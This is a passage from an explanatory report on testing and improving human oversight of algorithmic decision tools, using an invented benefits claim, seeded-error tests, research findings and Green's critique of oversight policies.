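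The wording of a question can also affect whether staff check the data before answering. *Questions* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example "Is the data up-to-date?", to which a caseworker can answer yes without checking. "What is the date on the earnings figure?" is harder to answer without looking.

There is little evidence for such prompts. Fischer and colleagues discussed their list with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it relevant, but have not tested whether it improves decisions. They cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of a statement better when the explanation took the form of a question, such as whether having a headache means that a patient has flu. That result is encouraging for the fourth question in the table, but it doesn't show that a caseworker would go on to phone Ms A.

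### When there are only seconds to act

An emergency nurse can't work through five steps while a patient's blood pressure is falling, which is partly why the FDA regulates software for urgent decisions. People are also bad at taking control at the last moment. Gaube and colleagues note that a person can take over safely from an AI system only if they already understand the situation, which someone who has just walked into the room does not. Staff therefore need to do most of the thinking beforehand.

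A hospital can decide in advance when staff should follow a flag and when they should stop. For the sepsis protocol in Hart's hospital, doctors and nurses could list the findings, such as a dialysis catheter, that rule out a large, fast dose of fluid. Any nurse who saw one could hold the dose and call a physician without first having to persuade a supervisor. No list will cover every patient, so nurses also need a general right to pause and call for help.

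Staff also need a safe default for when nobody can check the recommendation in time. Ignoring the tool can be dangerous if, for example, it has raised a sepsis alert, because untreated sepsis can kill. For a facial recognition match, the default should be to make no arrest on the match alone. For a benefits claim, it would usually be to keep paying, because the office can try to recover an overpayment later but can't undo the harm if a claimant goes a month without food.

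Where possible, staff should start with a step they can reverse. They can examine the patient and take blood without committing to a treatment. They can stop a slow infusion if the patient gets worse, but they can't easily take back a large dose they have already given. A detective who asks an employer for time cards loses only a day or two if the match was right.

Somebody should then review the decision soon afterwards, including decisions that followed the tool and seemed to go well. EDPS warns against treating the operator as a scapegoat. When a controller misses a critical alert, EDPS wants investigators to ask why there were so many alerts and why the procedures did not help. In Hart's case, reviewers should ask why the protocol had no exception for dialysis patients. If they asked only why a nurse objected or why a supervisor overruled him, the protocol would remain unchanged for the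 next shift.

### Ms A's sheet and the record of the decision

Ms A's caseworker has more time than a nurse, but not enough to collect the facts from six different screens. After writing her first view, she could open a single page:

| Item | Ms A's claim, 8 October (invented) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Suspend payment. The score is 71, and red starts at 70. |
| Outcome predicted | We are overpaying this claim for any reason, including our own mistakes. |
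| Hit rate | Last year we were overpaying 75 of 150 red claims. For self-employed people it was 3 of 12, which is too few to rely on. The supplier did not test the tool on self-employed people. |
| Inputs and dates | Self-employed (claim form, April). Average earnings of £900 a month (claim form, April). £1,600 paid into the bank (statement, September). Three addresses in two years (benefit records, September). Reply 12 days late (case system, July). No earlier overpayments (benefit records, September). |
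| Missing income | We have no earnings for September. The tool used the £900 average. |
| Does it change the result? | It could. The claim is red if she earned £925 or less and amber if she earned more. In past autumns she earned between £825 and £1,475 a month. |
| Never seen by the tool | Invoices, phone notes and the reasons for payments into her account. |
| Options | The caseworker can pay as normal, ask for documents while payment continues, or refer the claim to a colleague who knows self-employment. Suspending all or part of the payment needs a second caseworker's agreement. |

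Software could fill in most of this page, and the caseworker could read it in a minute or two. Someone in the office has to write the options, because no supplier knows who is allowed to approve a suspension there. The page leaves out the points for each input because the missing income is a better place to start, but the caseworker can open them.

She decides to ask for the accounts and records the decision:

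| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tool output | Version 3.2, score 71, red, suspend payment |
| First view, before seeing the score | Keep paying and ask about the bank payments. Depends on what she earned in September. |
| Facts checked | September bank statement: £1,600 received, including £600 from someone with the same surname. April claim form: £900 is a yearly average, not September's earnings. |
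| Gap | September earnings. The true figure could turn the claim amber. |
| Decision | Payment not suspended. September accounts requested. |
| Reason | The red label depends on an estimate that nobody has checked. Our rules also use a whole year's earnings, so one high month does not show an overpayment. |
| What would change this decision | Evidence that her earnings for the year are well above £10,800 |
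| Next step | Accounts due by 22 October. If they do not arrive, phone Ms A before considering suspension. If they do not explain the £600, ask her about it. |
| Outcome | To be completed when the claim is settled |

If the caseworker had suspended the payment, she would have had to fill in the same fields. If she had written only "Tool says red" under "Facts checked", the entry would have looked thin, and the second caseworker would have seen it before agreeing.

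The record takes about two minutes to write, and other people can use it. A caseworker who takes over the claim can see why payment continued without relying on an AI-written summary. If Ms A asks what part the tool played, the office can tell her. The data team can also compare records. If caseworkers give missing monthly earnings as the reason for not suspending payment in 20 records in a year, the office has good grounds to ask the supplier to stop comparing a yearly average with one month's bank payments.

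## Testing whether staff catch wrong recommendations

The caseworker noticed that Ms A's red label depended on an unchecked estimate, but one good decision doesn't show that the sheet on the screen works, because the caseworker may just be careful. To find out, the office would have to give many caseworkers a set of recommendations, including some it knew to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected.

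Asking staff whether they like the new sheet or trust the tool wouldn't show whether they catch more errors, though it would be cheaper than testing them. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight of AI at Oxford, says on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Confidence is no better a measure, because it had no clear relation to performance among the German hospital planners.

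The override rate at least measures what staff do, but it counts good and bad overrides together. To separate them, the office needs two rates:

- **Wrong recommendations rejected:** of all the wrong recommendations, the share that staff reject. This should be high.
- **Right recommendations rejected:** of all the right recommendations, the share that staff reject. This should be low.

Neither is enough alone, because a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100 percent on both.

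### An invented test of 400 cases

Suppose the office picks 400 past claims for which it has established whether it was overpaying. The tool is wrong about 60 of them. Ten caseworkers see only the score and colour with each file, and another ten see the tool's inputs, the gaps in its data and links to the source records. Each group decides all 400 claims, 40 per person.

| | Tool alone | Staff with score and colour | Staff with inputs, gaps and records |
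|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 340 | 17 of 340 (5%) | 34 of 340 (10%) |
| Total overrides | 0 | 29 | 70 |
| Correct final decisions | 340 | 335 | 342 |

With only the score and colour, staff corrected 12 of the tool's mistakes but rejected 17 of its right answers, so they got five fewer claims right than the tool alone. With the fuller display, they corrected three times as many mistakes (36) but rejected twice as many right answers (34), so they got only two more claims right than the tool alone.

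The total barely moves because there are so many more right recommendations to spoil than wrong ones to catch. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that staff reject, and *r* the share of right ones that they reject:

gain over the tool alone = *d* × *w* − *r* × (1 − *w*)

For the fuller display, this is 0.60 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.005, or two claims in 400. Staff improve on the tool only if *d* is more than (1 − *w*) ÷ *w* times *r*, which here is 5.7 times. It was four times *r* with the score and colour, and six times with the fuller display. If the tool were wrong in only 5 percent of cases, *d* would have to be more than 19 times *r*, so caseworkers who improve on a mediocre tool could easily make a more accurate one worse.

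The same skill helps far more where the tool is often wrong. The tool alone is right on 75 of the office's 150 red claims. If both rates held for those claims, staff with the score and colour would get about 86 right, and staff with the detailed sheet about 112. The office would have to check whether the rates do hold. The estimated gain is a good reason to put the detailed sheet on red claims, even though the sheet hardly changed the total for the 400.

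The total also treats all mistakes as equally serious. The fuller display led staff to catch 24 more wrong answers and reject 17 more right ones. If the 24 were people the tool wrongly flagged as overpaid, and the 17 were real overpayments that ran for a few more weeks, most offices should accept the exchange. But if the 24 were overpayments the tool had missed, and the 17 were people it had correctly cleared, staff with the fuller display would be stopping the income of 17 more people who were entitled to it. The office therefore needs to count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately.

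Chance matters too. Treating each decision as independent, the 95 percent intervals for wrong recommendations rejected run from about 12 to 32 percent and from 47 to 71 percent, so the improvement in detection is very unlikely to be luck. The difference between 335 and 342 correct decisions could easily be. (The true margins are wider, because one unusually careful caseworker affects 40 decisions.)

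A manager could learn almost none of this from the 70 overrides. A caseworker who rejected 70 of the 400 recommendations at random would have the same override rate. On average, that caseworker would catch between 10 and 11 wrong recommendations and overturn about 60 right ones, leaving 291 correct decisions.

### How to build the test

1. **Collect real failures.** Use the office's records of past challenges to build seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong. They should include missing inputs, records belonging to the wrong person, outdated records, and cases unlike any the tool has handled. Errors that somebody invents at a desk are likely to be too obvious.
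2. **Mix them with right recommendations.** Keep the share of errors close to what staff meet at work, because a test full of mistakes will make them more suspicious than usual.
3. **Assign people to displays at random.** A caseworker who has used the fuller display may go on looking for gaps after switching to the plain one, so each person should use only one.
4. **Keep the usual time and workload.** Include the phone calls, the end of the shift and the 15th case of the day.
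5. **Add a group with no recommendation.** Without it, the office can't tell whether staff would do better without the tool.
6. **Record the time each decision takes.**

Suppose staff take four minutes per claim with the plain display and seven with the fuller one. Over 400 claims, the fuller display adds 20 hours, or 50 minutes for each additional wrong recommendation caught. Correcting a wrongful suspension takes this office three hours, so the fuller display may well save time overall on claims where suspension is likely.

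A test in the first week could overstate how well staff will catch the tool's errors later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on AI assistance that gives people direct answers. People relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece that gives no figures, but he advises testing people after repeated exposure, which the office could easily do by repeating the test after six months.

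The results should also be broken down by type of error. The 60 errors might divide like this:

| Seeded error | Cases | Caught with score and colour | Caught with inputs, gaps and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Outdated record | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong person's record | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar case | 15 | 4 | 4 |

Ms A's claim belongs in the top row, where the fuller display makes the most difference. The display makes no difference for unfamiliar cases, such as a claimant whose sales website pays her every three months, because the tool has no input for that and so has nothing to display. Each row has only 15 cases, but a gap between 13 and four is large enough to act on.

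The office should compare groups of claimants in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 60 errors concerned self-employed people. If staff caught eight of those and 28 of the other 40, self-employed people would be getting much less protection from the same caseworkers. The office also needs to compare how often staff overrule correct recommendations for each group, since they may be quicker to overrule the tool in favour of people they identify with.

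### Seeding errors in live work

Closed claims are the safest material for a test because nobody's income depends on the answer and the office can remove names. But caseworkers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, which is a reason to put deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal queue.

An office should never test its staff by attaching a false recommendation to a real person's open claim, because that person would be harmed if the caseworker missed it. It can instead use an invented claimant, with software that blocks any resulting payment, letter or suspension. In an emergency room, even an invented patient takes a nurse away from a real one, so hospitals should run these tests as simulations outside the nurses' shifts.

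Staff should know that the queue sometimes contains test cases, though not which ones, and should learn the answers soon afterwards. Managers should not use individual scores for discipline. Six seeded errors are too few to judge anyone by, and caseworkers who fear punishment for missing one will reject more recommendations, including correct ones.

### Establishing the right answer

The invented office knows the right answer for each of last year's 10,000 claims because it investigated them all. Most organisations learn the outcome only in cases where they acted. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a child protection team may hear nothing more about a family it chose not to investigate.

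As in a local validation, such an organisation could investigate a random sample of the cases nobody acted on. A benefits office could also give two experienced caseworkers extra time and documents, hide the tool's output from them, and have each decide separately, with a third settling disagreements. It should keep the claims they disagree about, because dropping them would make the test easier than the job. Past staff decisions are a poor substitute for either method because staff may have followed the tool's label, as may have happened with the Home Office's visa refusals.

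Seeded errors avoid much of this difficulty. The office can take a claim whose correct answer it has already established, remove one month's earnings or attach another person's bank statement, and rerun the tool until it produces a wrong recommendation. The correct answer stays the same, and the file must still contain enough information for a careful caseworker to find it, because otherwise the test result will depend on luck.

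Forecasts need a different definition of "wrong", because a forecast of a 30 percent risk of harm is not necessarily mistaken if the child is unharmed. The office can count a recommendation as wrong if correcting the inputs would change it. This definition let researchers use Allegheny County's scoring fault to test whether staff caught wrong recommendations.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

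An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also shows that frequent overrides can be misleading. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives the details of the experiment.

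Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock (for the hiring task) or decided how much borrowed money to return (for the lending task). The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to no AI system, 474 to a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. They told participants which kind they had.

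Participants did not follow either system very often. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two points, participants picked the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with an AI system earned no more than those without one.

The generic system changed whom these professionals chose even though they often overrode it, so counting overrides would make them look more vigilant than they were. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants' resistance to the systems lost them the financial benefit without keeping out the bias. Their own preferences also affected their choices, to a similar extent with or without AI.

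Adding up numbers for a few euros is unlike a real job, and the researchers did not test their models on separate data, so the recommendations may have been less accurate than they appeared. In interviews, though, participants said they had no feedback on whether their decisions were right, a problem that also exists in real offices. A seeded test produces the data on performance and possible biases that EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision makers.

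*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) suggests that other hiring research points the opposite way. But the 90 percent rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often recruiters follow unbiased recommendations. If they follow both kinds 90 percent of the time, they aren't telling them apart.

### When people and AI do better together

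Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

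People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). For tasks with a fixed set of options, like most decisions in a benefits office, the second figure was −0.27. In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as happens in Ms A's office.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate the difference:

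| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, and it means the office's test needs a group of caseworkers who see no recommendations. If that group got 350 of the 400 claims right, the 342 that caseworkers got right with the fuller display would be a reason to doubt the tool, even though 342 is better than 335.

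*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the 2024 analysis to cover newer systems, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was similar. People with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task also did better. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

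Results from live work are harder to interpret because often nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. The decisions in Douglas County and the reversals in the Texas Medicare pilot both have this problem. The 2025 field trial of a child protection score avoided it by measuring injuries to children. That is better evidence than any override count, but a manager can't use it to learn which part of the screen helped.

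### Green's objection to human oversight

The figure of 335 is consistent with the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that they share two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, because it's generally assumed that they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt bad tools and blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

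His evidence includes London police who believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were, and American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

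Green thinks that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He still wants people to supervise algorithms, but he wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He believes some uses, such as facial recognition by police, are unjust even when the tool is accurate, so better oversight would not make them acceptable to him.

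People do sometimes catch errors, as the call workers in Allegheny County appear to have done. Green acknowledges the study of those workers but sets it against others in which errors misled experts. The meta-analyses suggest that either can happen, depending on the task and on how good people are at it without help.

Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the person and the system alone. Catching 36 errors out of 60 would be an achievement by the second standard, even though 342 is barely better than 340. They also spread oversight among several people. A caseworker corrects one claim, a developer watches for falling accuracy, and a compliance officer can demand changes. This answers Green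 only if the developer and the compliance officer do their jobs, and it is close to the institutional oversight he proposes.

Green is right to put the burden of proof on agencies. An agency that presents its staff as the safeguard should be able to show how many wrong recommendations they catch. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way but accepts that testing is slower and more costly than a checklist. For a tool that can stop someone's income, the testing is worth a few days of caseworkers' time.

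### What to change after the test

Before the test, the office should decide which results would lead to which actions, because a manager who has already paid for the tool will be tempted to explain away bad results.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff miss errors that the records would expose, or need more time than they have to find them | Redesign the display and test it again |
| Staff catch more wrong recommendations but also reject many more right ones | Redesign it to show what would confirm a recommendation, and use the fuller version where the tool is most often wrong |
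| Staff miss one type of error, or errors about one group, with every display | Narrow the tool's use so that it makes no recommendation in those cases |
| Staff make fewer harmful mistakes without the tool | Withdraw it |
| Staff can't catch serious errors in time, and the tool is too inaccurate to follow unchecked | Withdraw it |

Given these invented results, the office would adopt the fuller display for red claims and look for a better way to show that a record belongs to somebody else. It would also stop using the tool to score claimants whose income arrives in ways the tool has no input for. The office could not yet rule out withdrawing the tool, because it would still need the results from caseworkers who saw no recommendation.

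While it waits, the organisation should not rely on staff who see only the score and colour to protect people from wrong recommendations. EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. If staff miss 48 of 60 wrong recommendations, following that advice means that someone should check the records behind a red label before any suspension goes ahead.
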